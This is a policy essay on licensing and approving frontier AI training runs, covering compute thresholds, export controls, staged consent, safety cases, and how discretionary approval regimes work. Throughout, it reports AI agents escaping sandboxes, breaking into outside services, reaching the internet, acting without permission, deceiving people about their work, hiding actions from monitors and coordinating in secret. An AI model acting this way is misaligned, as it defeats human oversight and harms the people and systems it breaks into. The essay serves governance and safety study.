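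The computing capacity above which a site needs a licence should be derived from the training threshold. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, requiring a licence above 10^18 FLOP/s would cover any single site that could finish such a run in six months at 60% utilisation. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the licence requirement would start at 10^19 FLOP/s. The rule must also specify whether capacity is measured at a chip's 8-bit or 16-bit speed, since otherwise whether a site needs a licence could depend on which speed its owner reports.

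The best argument for a trigger as low as ControlAI's is that a developer might combine many small sites. Regulators could address this in a less burdensome way by having sites between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s register and name their largest customers, and requiring a full licence only for larger sites.

### Would developers move their runs abroad?

If an American law required approval, Calder could try to rent its 50,000 chips in another country. A developer that expects a refusal has much more to gain from leaving than one that only wants to avoid the wait. Calder could avoid most of the losses from waiting by applying early, but a refusal would mean losing the whole model.

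A relocated run would have few places to go. Erben and colleagues note that few companies have clusters big enough for such runs, and that the clusters are fairly concentrated geographically. This gives countries that host the clusters an advantage over those that don't. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need another government's help to obtain a cloud company's records. The EU instead relies on access to its market. A developer that trains a model in Texas must still follow the AI Act to sell it in France. An approval law could likewise ban the sale of any model whose training broke the rule, wherever the training took place. That would strongly deter a company that depends on sales, but not one that trains a model only for internal use.

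A law could also apply to Calder as an American company, wherever its chips are. To escape the law, Calder would then have to move its headquarters and probably many of its staff, as well as the run. That is a much bigger step than signing a contract with a foreign data centre, though a new company could start abroad.

The United States has more direct power over foreign data centres through its control of chip exports. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access, which means renting chips in someone else's data centre. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that companies in restricted countries could otherwise get around limits on chip shipments by renting in a third country. The rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere will provide a company based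 in China or another restricted country with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in export law. That is about 750 H100 chips, or roughly 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, close to the 10^18 FLOP/s that would suit a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Several parts of the rule would be useful for enforcing training approvals. It applies to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also covers training models for restricted companies, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains, so these companies can't avoid it by having another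 company do the training.

But the rule depends on the customer's country, not on whether anyone approved the run, so Calder, an American company, could rent the same chips freely. The rule requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but recipients based in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. To stop relocation, Congress could add a condition barring data centres with American chips from hosting a run above the threshold without proof of approval.

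Congress might have to pass that condition itself, because a company could argue in court that the new rule goes beyond the existing law. The bureau had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside export controls, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Export controls also work only while developers need American technology. The United States has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few and were trying to build their own, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He thinks the Chinese companies are probably many years behind. If he is wrong, a developer may be able to rent a large cluster that no American rule covers.

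### Training spread over many sites

A developer can train parts of a model at several data centres and combine the results over long-distance links, although slow links may leave chips idle. Suppose the licence trigger is 10^18 FLOP/s and a developer wants to perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. At 40% utilisation, it would need four sites just below the trigger. If the links reduced utilisation to 20%, it would need seven. Under ControlAI's trigger, it would need at least 33 sites, or 65 at the lower utilisation. Each extra site adds contracts, staff and chances for someone to notice.

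A low trigger makes it harder to split a run across sites undetected, but adding up the compute at all the sites is a more complete answer. The American rule on remote access does this for "linked data centres", including sites that share resources or balance work between them as one system. An approval law could count all the compute available to one customer, whoever owns the buildings. Officials would still have to discover that the sites belong together. If each cloud company reports its large customers, and who owns them, to the same authority, officials can see that one developer is renting from four companies, which none of the four could see alone. Such reporting works much less well when the sites are in countries that don't share records.

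Baker and colleagues say an international system must also detect collections of chips that are spread out. They add that a developer could combine a small hidden cluster with some undeclared use of a known one, each too small to attract attention. To leave a margin of safety, they suggest that officials look for violations half the size of the limit, since two of them together could reach it.

### International limits on compute

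An agreement between governments would leave developers with fewer countries to move a run to. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a detailed draft of such an agreement in 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be allowed but monitored. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor.

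The low limit on cluster size gives inspectors a lot of time. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a single hidden cluster just below the limit is not a great danger. But governments would have to find and register a very large number of small clusters, many of them in universities and ordinary companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends first ruling out as much hardware as possible as incapable of supporting a large training run, then checking that the rest is not being used for one.

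MIRI's draft would also restrict research that makes AI more efficient, because a fixed limit on compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve. This restriction may be the hardest part to enforce, since a researcher with a new idea uses far less space and electricity than a data centre. Baker and colleagues think limiting compute probably can't permanently prevent a given ability from spreading. They would use verification to give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences. MIRI's team accepts that progress in AI could undermine its agreement and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

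The talks between the United States and China are much less ambitious. They held a first AI dialogue in September 2026, led by Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, and agreed to create a channel for reporting serious incidents. They set the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News). Bessent said beforehand that the talks would also cover sharing methods for testing AI, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). None of these plans would limit training or let inspectors into a data centre.

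Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

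The US-China AI incident channel depends on domestic laws. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own large AI companies report serious incidents. Limits on training also depend on domestic laws, because neither government could assure the other that no large unapproved run was under way unless it knew about the runs on its own territory.

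## What can a regulator judge before a model exists?

Before a run starts, officials can judge the developer's precautions far better than they can judge the future model. They can try to break into the data centre and time how long staff take to stop a job. They can forecast how well the model will predict text, but not whether it will deceive its users or try to escape the system it is trained in. In 2026, OpenAI learned about such behaviour mostly from models it was already training or testing, which is a strong argument for approving training runs in stages.

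### From filing to consent

Suppose Calder has finished Wren and wants to start its larger run on 1 March. It applies on 1 December for permission to use up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 2.3 × 10^26 of it for pre-training and the rest for reinforcement learning. The training licence that ControlAI proposes would require Calder to file detailed plans for managing risk, including shutdown procedures. Officials would need more than that to reach a decision. A fuller application might look like this:

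| Part | What Calder files | How officials could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Model size, data, maximum compute, sites, training methods | Compare it with chip contracts |
| Forecast | Results of small runs and a prediction for the large one | Repeat one of the small runs |
| Previous model | Tests of Wren and reports of its misbehaviour | Run their own tests on Wren |
| Security of the weights | Who can reach the weights, and how | Hire specialists to try to steal a dummy file |
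| Containment | How the training system is cut off from other computers | Have Wren try to get out |
| Monitoring | What the monitors watch and whom they alert | Stage a fake escape |
| Stopping | Who can halt the run, and how | Order a stop without warning and time it |

Officials read the file in December and send back questions. They ask why the forecast leaves out reinforcement learning, and they ask Calder to have Wren try to break out of the system in which its successor will train. Wren escapes through a service that installs software. Calder closes the gap, and Wren's next attempt, in January, fails. In February the authority consents, with conditions. Calder must keep the training system off the internet, report any escape within an hour, hand over copies of the weights at agreed points for testing, and get further consent before beginning reinforcement learning. The law determines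 how much discretion officials would have had to refuse an application that was in good order.

### Forecasts from smaller runs

Calder can predict the new model's loss by training several small models and extending the trend. Suppose runs of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP end with losses of 2.10, 2.00 and 1.92. Calder's engineers estimate that no amount of training would bring the loss below 1.60, because some text is unpredictable. The excess over 1.60 is 0.50, 0.40 and 0.32, so it shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute. At 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP the excess should be about 0.24, which gives a loss of 1.84.

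Developers often restate the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Calder's forecast loss of 1.84 gives a perplexity of about 6.3, so the model's prediction of the next token should be about as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, measured by perplexity and other tests.

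An authority could use that idea before training, since perplexity is one of the few results a developer can forecast well. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Officials could make the figures comparable by choosing the text themselves, keeping it secret and measuring the error per character, but the figures would still miss the gains from reasoning. Calder's reinforcement learning might turn a model that writes about hacking into one that hacks, while barely changing its perplexity.

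The forecast is still useful for checking the run. If the loss on day 30 is well below the predicted curve, Calder has either found a better method or changed its plan, and officials should ask which.

### Tests of the previous model

A developer's next large model will probably be able to do most of what its last one could. If Wren can break into well-defended computers, officials should assume that its successor can too, and set the conditions accordingly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly requires the company to have safeguards in place during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity and extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts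 major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

The previous model is a much worse guide to how the next one will behave. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra soon after GPT-6 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the thezvi newsletter's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The report said the newer model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. Officials who had relied on tests of GPT-6 Astra would have expected better behavior.

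OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6, which suggests the company thinks the problem arose in post-training. If so, a regulator could reasonably have approved the pre-training, but should have looked more closely just before the reinforcement learning.

### The training pauses of 2026

Much of the new evidence comes from failures with AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI trains and tests them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to limit what a model can reach. In July 2026, agents in its internal cybersecurity tests got around those limits and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports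 that the agents also broke into four other services, which it does not name.

OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and wanted "more evidence of alignment" before proceeding, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alignment here means that a model does what people intend. In an interview quoted by thezvi, Altman said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

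On 20 September another model exploited a configuration error during training and reached the internet. OpenAI paused training again, this time for its most capable models. It set teams of agents to attack its own research systems, repaired the flaws they found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and cut training off from the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. An 11-day pause would cost Calder about $26 million, an eighth of its budget for chips.

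Anthropic has also restricted its newest models' access to the internet, starting about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Anthropic also delayed pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks, but says the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

OpenAI decided for itself both times when it was safe to resume. The September escape came about a month after it had announced tighter security in response to the July escape. During a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI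 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified this. An authority with inspectors could have required that check before training resumed.

### Security, containment and stopping

Officials can test the developer's security by having specialists try to steal a dummy file from Calder's servers. If the specialists succeed within a week, thieves could probably steal the real weights. If they fail, a foreign intelligence service with more time and better tools might still succeed.

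Containment has the same weakness, and it is worse here because the attacker is the model that Calder hasn't trained yet. During the September pause, OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in the company's own settings, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says it found no easy route out that agents could use without its monitors noticing. That is useful evidence about the agents it had in September, but a stronger model may find what they missed, and may find it quickly. According to OpenAI, one model took about an hour to find a hole in its sandbox. It had been told to post its results only to the company's Slack, an internal messaging service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to participants and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

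Officials can at least require simple defences that they know how to check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls training without live internet access the responsible approach for now, and the company gives its models stored copies of web pages instead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted whether cutting data centres off from the internet would be worth the trouble for a company acting alone, since its researchers might have to move into the data centres. A legal condition would answer part of his objection, because Calder's domestic rivals would face the same burden. Inspectors would still have to test the separation, since reading the plan would not have revealed September's configuration error.

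The results for monitoring are more encouraging. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weak evidence, since OpenAI built the monitors after studying that incident. The September breach was a fairer test. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Both results come from OpenAI and cover breaches that somebody noticed, so they can't be used to estimate how many the monitors missed. OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, so good results with Wren may overstate how well Calder could monitor Wren's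 successor.

Cost is not a good reason for weak monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's output takes 20% as much compute as producing it. If Calder spends 4 × 10^25 FLOP generating attempts during reinforcement learning, monitoring all of them would take another 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $5.6 million at Heim and Koessler's price.

A plan for stopping is the easiest part to test. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that must authorise a research job before a model produces any output for it. When someone orders a stop, the service cuts off further output within 35 seconds, and if the service fails, every request is refused (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Under OpenAI's August rules, staff should pause the affected activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Together with September's 15 minutes for detection and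 the 35 seconds for the cutoff, this means a model could be out of control for about 46 minutes before its output stopped.

CIOL points out that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Officials could get some of these figures by ordering surprise stops. A drill can't show whether managers will stop a real run when each idle day costs more than $2 million, so the authority should be able to order the stop itself. Stopping a model's output also can't undo what the model has already done on someone else's computer.

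### What OpenAI would put in a safety case

On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed a way to bring this evidence together. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new abilities make it hard to be as rigorous about AI models as engineers are about aircraft or nuclear power.

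Safety cases usually concern a finished system that someone wants to deploy, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them that way. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training. A case for training has to cover a model that changes throughout the run, so it can't rest mainly on tests of that model. OpenAI accepts this in *Managing frontier AI risk*, saying it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment.

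The technical part of the proposed guidelines, one of three, covers alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers would check their training tasks for ways to cheat and penalise models that try. They would also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels of recognition that would block the run. The automated graders that score a model's work would not see its written reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Otherwise the model might learn to write reasoning that earns high scores, and people monitoring it would lose a useful warning.

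Under the operational part, the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. Staff would also write "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. Under the last part, which covers investigations, developers would keep records that agents can't alter, look for the root cause of each incident and publish what they found.

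An authority could check many of these items without much judgement, such as whether the records are tamper-proof or whether three people signed the form. It is harder to decide how much risk is acceptable once all the safeguards are in place, how much a model's awareness of being tested should count towards blocking a run, and whether a fix has dealt with the cause of an incident or only with its latest form. Under the guidelines, the developer's own executives make these decisions. They know the system best, but they also gain the most from continuing.

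Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks the full list would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted escape as an incident even if the sandbox held. Otherwise, Calder could have no incidents on record even if its model tried to escape every night, and an authority judging the run midway would miss what may be its best warning.

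OpenAI has since put part of the proposal into practice. Every research job in which agents produce output must now be linked to an approved safety case before Control Room authorises it. The approval is internal, but an authority could use the same mechanism by requiring its own consent before a job is authorised.

### One consent or several?

With a single consent on 1 March, Calder would know before spending its $210 million that it could finish the run if it kept to the conditions, and officials would need to review only one file. But they would decide before seeing any of the kind of evidence that led OpenAI to stop in 2026. According to OpenAI, most of its agents were supposed to work in isolation, but reinforcement learning in May and June led them to start communicating on a shared message board. In an application filed the previous winter, OpenAI could have described the planned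 isolation accurately without mentioning a message board.

Developers already test models in stages. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies typically call for tests during training, before release and after release, and set conditions for halting development. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Consent in stages would add a regulator's decision to some of these reviews.

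The difficult part is choosing when to test. OpenAI's 2023 plan was to test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods. A law would probably use plain compute, which is easier to check, but testing at each doubling would then work badly for Calder. Its run lasts 90 days at a steady 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day. If the first test came at 10^25 FLOP, the tests would fall on days 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48. Pre-training ends on day 69, so all of the reinforcement learning would come after the last test.

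A better schedule would depend on the kind of training. During pre-training, the model only predicts text and has no tools, so officials can test a saved copy while the run continues. The authority should require a new consent before reinforcement learning begins, because that is when the model starts to act. After that, the authority could test the model after set amounts of reinforcement learning and whenever the monitors report a serious attempt by the model to escape.

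A ten-day wait before the reinforcement learning would cost Calder about $23 million if its chips sat idle. Calder could avoid most of this cost by giving officials a nearly finished copy of the model on day 60, nine days before pre-training ended. Once it ended, they would check only what had changed.

By that stage Calder has spent about $160 million, but a refusal would not waste all of it. Calder could keep the base model and reapply with safer training tasks, much as OpenAI plans to reuse the base of GPT-6.1 Astra. The authority would probably answer "not yet", which is easier for it to give and for a developer to accept than a permanent refusal.

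### Do officials know enough to decide?

Critics of prior approval can fairly ask how a regulator could judge a training run that even the developer doesn't fully understand. A regulator that guessed would sometimes block safe runs and approve dangerous ones, and its approval might falsely reassure people.

The usual reply is that the developer has to argue that its run is safe, and officials only have to find flaws in that argument, not design a safe run themselves. If Calder claims that its sandbox will contain the new model and its only evidence is a test with Wren, an official can see that the evidence is inadequate without knowing how to build a sandbox. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found suggest that outsiders with good access can do this well. Common standards would help too. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that standards could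 create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

But reviewing an argument properly takes a lot of work. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its safeguards for training and internal use, with access to saved models, source code, data and staff. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. That is about 100 person-weeks on the single question of whether models could secretly work against their developers, compared with the 40 imagined earlier for a careful review of a whole application.

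Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that hard tests do not elicit it, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Before 1 March, Calder could make the first three claims about Wren but not about a model it hadn't yet trained. Officials could examine the planned training tasks for obvious ways to cheat. They would have to wait for the checkpoints to judge the rest.

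Apollo's terms also show why an authority would need legal powers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, and Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

The reply is weakest where the developer has overlooked a danger, because a reviewer who checks only the listed hazards may overlook it too. Officials could ask for the pre-mortems and any written objections from Calder's staff, along with the safety case that its executives signed. An engineer who thinks the agents will find a way to talk to each other may have said so in a pre-mortem or an objection.

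## What makes approval discretionary rather than routine?

Approval is discretionary if officials may refuse a developer that has met every published condition. Few laws say plainly whether they may, so readers usually have to infer it from the published criteria, who bears the burden of proof, the deadline for a decision, what happens if officials miss it, whether they must give written reasons, and whether a court can overturn the decision. The share of applications refused is often cited but is a much worse guide.

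In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) proposes a similar test for American reviews of AI models before release. She contrasts a process that has published thresholds and time limits with discretion that rests on relationships and, too often, on politics.

### One application under two laws

Suppose two countries require consent for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and their laws differ only in these six clauses.

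| Clause | Checklist Act | Judgement Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Officials must consent if the application meets twelve listed conditions | Officials may consent if they consider the risk acceptable |
| Burden of proof | Officials must show that the developer has not met a condition | The developer must show that the run is safe enough |
| Deadline | 60 days | None |
| Silence | Counts as consent after 60 days | The developer may not start |
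| Written reasons | Officials must name the unmet condition and their evidence | None required |
| Appeal | A court can re-examine the facts and order consent | A court can check only that officials followed the procedure |

Calder files the same application in both countries on 1 December, for a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP that starts on 1 March. The application meets all twelve conditions. But an official reading the test results notices that copies of Wren, Calder's previous model, sometimes left notes for each other in a shared folder. None of the conditions covers this, and the official worries that a stronger model could use such notes to coordinate an escape.

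Under the Checklist Act, officials can't refuse consent because of this worry. They can ask Calder about the notes, but they must consent by 30 January. After that date Calder has consent even if officials haven't given it, and the run starts on 1 March.

Under the Judgement Act, officials ask Calder to show that the new model won't coordinate in this way, which Calder can't do because the model doesn't exist yet. It sends more tests of Wren in January, officials ask for different ones in February, and 1 March passes without a decision. By 30 April the idle chips have cost Calder about $140 million. It has no refusal to appeal against and no reasons to answer, so it uses the chips for something smaller and withdraws the application, which the official statistics count as a withdrawal rather than a refusal.

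Now suppose Calder had forgotten to include one of its security tests. Officials under the Checklist Act would refuse the application within a few weeks and name the missing test. Calder would reapply with the test and still start on time. Official records would then show one refusal under the Checklist Act and none under the Judgement Act, even though only the Judgement Act stopped a run.

The approval criteria and the burden of proof determine whether officials can stop a run because of a danger the criteria don't list. Hardly anyone can prove before training that a model will be safe, or that it will be dangerous, so whichever side bears the burden will usually lose. Governments can shift the burden without changing much else. In January 2026, for example, the United States stopped presuming that it would deny export licences for some advanced chips and began reviewing applications case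 by case, for exporters that met certain security, testing and production criteria, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026).

The other four clauses set rules for how officials use their power. A legislature could give officials wide discretion to refuse and still require a prompt decision, written reasons and a serious appeal. De Mooy would let officials choose only from a fixed set of outcomes, such as consent with conditions or a limited delay for more evidence, and require them to explain each choice in writing.

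She would also let a release go ahead if officials missed the deadline. That protects developers, but applying the same rule to training runs would be risky if the authority were short of staff. In the earlier example of 17 reviewers facing 68 applications, automatic consent would let 51 runs start without a careful review. A missed deadline could instead send the case to a more senior official, who would have ten days to decide. American export law has a similar rule, but it hasn't prevented long delays.

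### Why the refusal rate misleads

Imagine three authorities, each in a country where developers are considering 40 large runs. None of the authorities has ever refused an application.

Three approval systems, each covering 40 developers, could all have a refusal rate of zero and still have very different effects. In the first, officials approve all 40 applications without reading them carefully, so the veto has no effect. In the second, the veto works. Five developers don't apply because they know their security is too weak, and three withdraw after difficult questions. Officials approve the other 32 applications, 14 of them after the developers change their plans. The third system does harm because it is so slow and unpredictable that 25 developers never apply, including many with safe plans. Officials approve the 15 applications they receive.

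A high refusal rate is just as ambiguous. It could mean that officials are strict, that the published conditions are unclear, or that applying takes so little time and money that developers apply even when approval is unlikely.

Better data would separate these cases:

| Data | If the veto is empty | If the veto works |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts compared with approved plans | Almost identical | Real changes to security, containment or the size of the run |
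| Withdrawals | Mostly for business reasons | Often soon after officials raise a problem |
| Outsiders' review of a random sample of approvals | Finds serious flaws | Finds few |
| Applications with a flaw planted by auditors | Usually pass | Usually fail |
| Plans that developers drop before applying | Few, and unrelated to the rules | Mostly plans that would have failed |

The last row is the hardest to fill in, because an authority has no records on a developer that never applied. It is also the only row that would reveal the problem with the third authority, whose developers dropped many safe plans. To fill it in, auditors would need access to companies' internal plans, or at least confidential interviews with the people who made them.

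No approval regime publishes all of this, but three American ones publish enough to show how much the refusal rate can hide.

| Regime | Cases | Approved | Approved with changes or in part | Returned | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court, 2025 | 257 | 61% | 38% | – | 1% |
| Export licences, fiscal year 2023 | 37,943 | 85% | No separate figure | 13% | 2% |
| Enhanced-pathogen research, under the 2017 framework | 4 | None | 3 | – | 1 |

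### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the US government may tap communications or search property to gather foreign intelligence. Its approval looks like a formality based on its 1996 record, when it received 839 applications and granted all of them without changes (Department of Justice, 1997).

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* explains that since 2015 the law has required the courts' administrators to publish their own figures. These show the court modifying or denying a much larger share of applications than the government's count of final applications does. The Department of Justice (2026) reports both counts for 2025. The government filed 254 final applications, of which 250 asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified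 the proposed orders in eight of them, or 3%. The administrators counted 257 proposed applications, of which the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

The two counts differ because the administrators count what happened to drafts, while the Justice Department starts with final versions. The government must normally show the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a hearing, and it can change or drop the draft if the court objects. The administrators' total is larger by three, which is also the number of full denials. That suggests the government dropped those three drafts once it knew the court would refuse. A training authority that held informal talks before accepting applications, and published figures only for final ones, would hide its refusals in the same way.

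These figures are good evidence that the court does more than approve applications automatically, but they don't measure how much its changes matter. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a modification when the court shortens the surveillance, adds a reporting duty, changes the description of a target or alters the privacy safeguards. Some of these changes may be minor. But the count also leaves out cases in which the government answered the court's questions by adding facts to its application without changing the proposed order. In 2024 the court modified about 20% of applications and fully denied none. The share modified rose to 32% in 2025, possibly because the court became stricter or because the drafts got worse.

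The court does sometimes refuse on a point of law. In January 2025 it rejected a surveillance technique because the proposed use didn't meet the statute's requirements, according to ODNI (2025), the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. The office published a redacted version of the court's opinion that July. Although the court looks like a discretionary body, it was applying a written legal test when it refused.

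The people under surveillance aren't there to argue against an application to the court. A training authority would have the same weakness, because the people whom a dangerous model might harm wouldn't be there when Calder made its case. When an application raises a new or significant legal question, the court must appoint an outside adviser unless it finds that inappropriate. It made seven such appointments in 2024, when there were 352 applications. A training authority could similarly pay an outside specialist to argue against consent whenever a run involved a new method.

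### Export licences

American companies need a licence to export many products with military uses. In fiscal year 2023, officials approved 85% of applications, returned 13% without action and denied 2%, taking 38 days on average, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. A company whose application is returned still can't export, so 15% of applications failed. Officials return an application when they can't fix a defect that prevents them from processing it. The published totals don't show how many returned applications were only missing a form and how many had a problem that would have led to a denial.

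The average also hides the difficult cases. In 2023, officials denied only 0.3% of applications to export a large group of less sensitive military items. But Shepardson reported for Reuters that in fiscal year 2022 they denied or returned about 30% of applications for exports to China and took 77 days on average, compared with about 40 for all applications. A training authority should publish separate figures for its largest or riskiest runs, because dozens of easy approvals could otherwise hide how it handled them.

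The results also depend on whether one counts applications or their value. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) covers applications involving Chinese organisations on the Entity List of foreign organisations that need special licences to receive American goods. From 2018 to 2023, officials denied, revoked or returned 33% of these applications, representing 62% of the total value. The 62% is a rough figure because the values are exporters' estimates and many licences go partly unused. Similarly, an authority that refused one training run of 10^28 FLOP and approved nine of 10^26 would have a refusal rate of 10% but would have stopped more than 90% of the planned compute.

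The bureau attributes its high approval rate to publishing its policy towards each organisation on the list, so that exporters mostly apply for licences they expect to get. On this account, much of the veto's effect comes from deterring applications. That is plausible, but it comes from the agency whose record is in question, and an agency that approved nearly everything could give the same explanation.

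The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* is much more critical of the bureau's past. It accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, and says officials granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. On those figures, approvals fell from about 130 a quarter to about five. The 2024 paper had defended many of the earlier approvals, which followed policies set in 2019 and 2020 and included office furniture and exercise equipment for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Both administrations worked under the same 2018 law, so a company could not have predicted its chances from the statute alone.

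In an independent check, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) found that licensing officers were adequately preventing controlled items from being wrongly approved for China. Its auditors examined 76 of 17,801 approved applications and found none that broke the export rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. If the sample was random, finding no violations is still compatible with an error rate of almost 4%, or nearly 700 licences. The auditors checked whether approvals followed the rules, which is a good test of routine approval but can't show whether officials used their discretion wisely.

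### Delay as a form of refusal

Officials must decide an export application within 90 days or refer it to the president. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the steps. The bureau has nine days for a first review, other agencies then have 30 days to respond, and two committees settle disagreements. The clock stops in only a few situations, such as while officials wait for the applicant to answer a question.

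The official average was 62 days in 2025, within the deadline, and the bureau calls this expeditious. But 56% of the firms in the CSIS survey reported average waits of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the deadline. Part of the gap comes from the survey's sample, because only 31 firms answered, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry, and firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. Another part may come from the official average, which covers applications processed during the year, so undecided applications don't raise it, however long they have been waiting.

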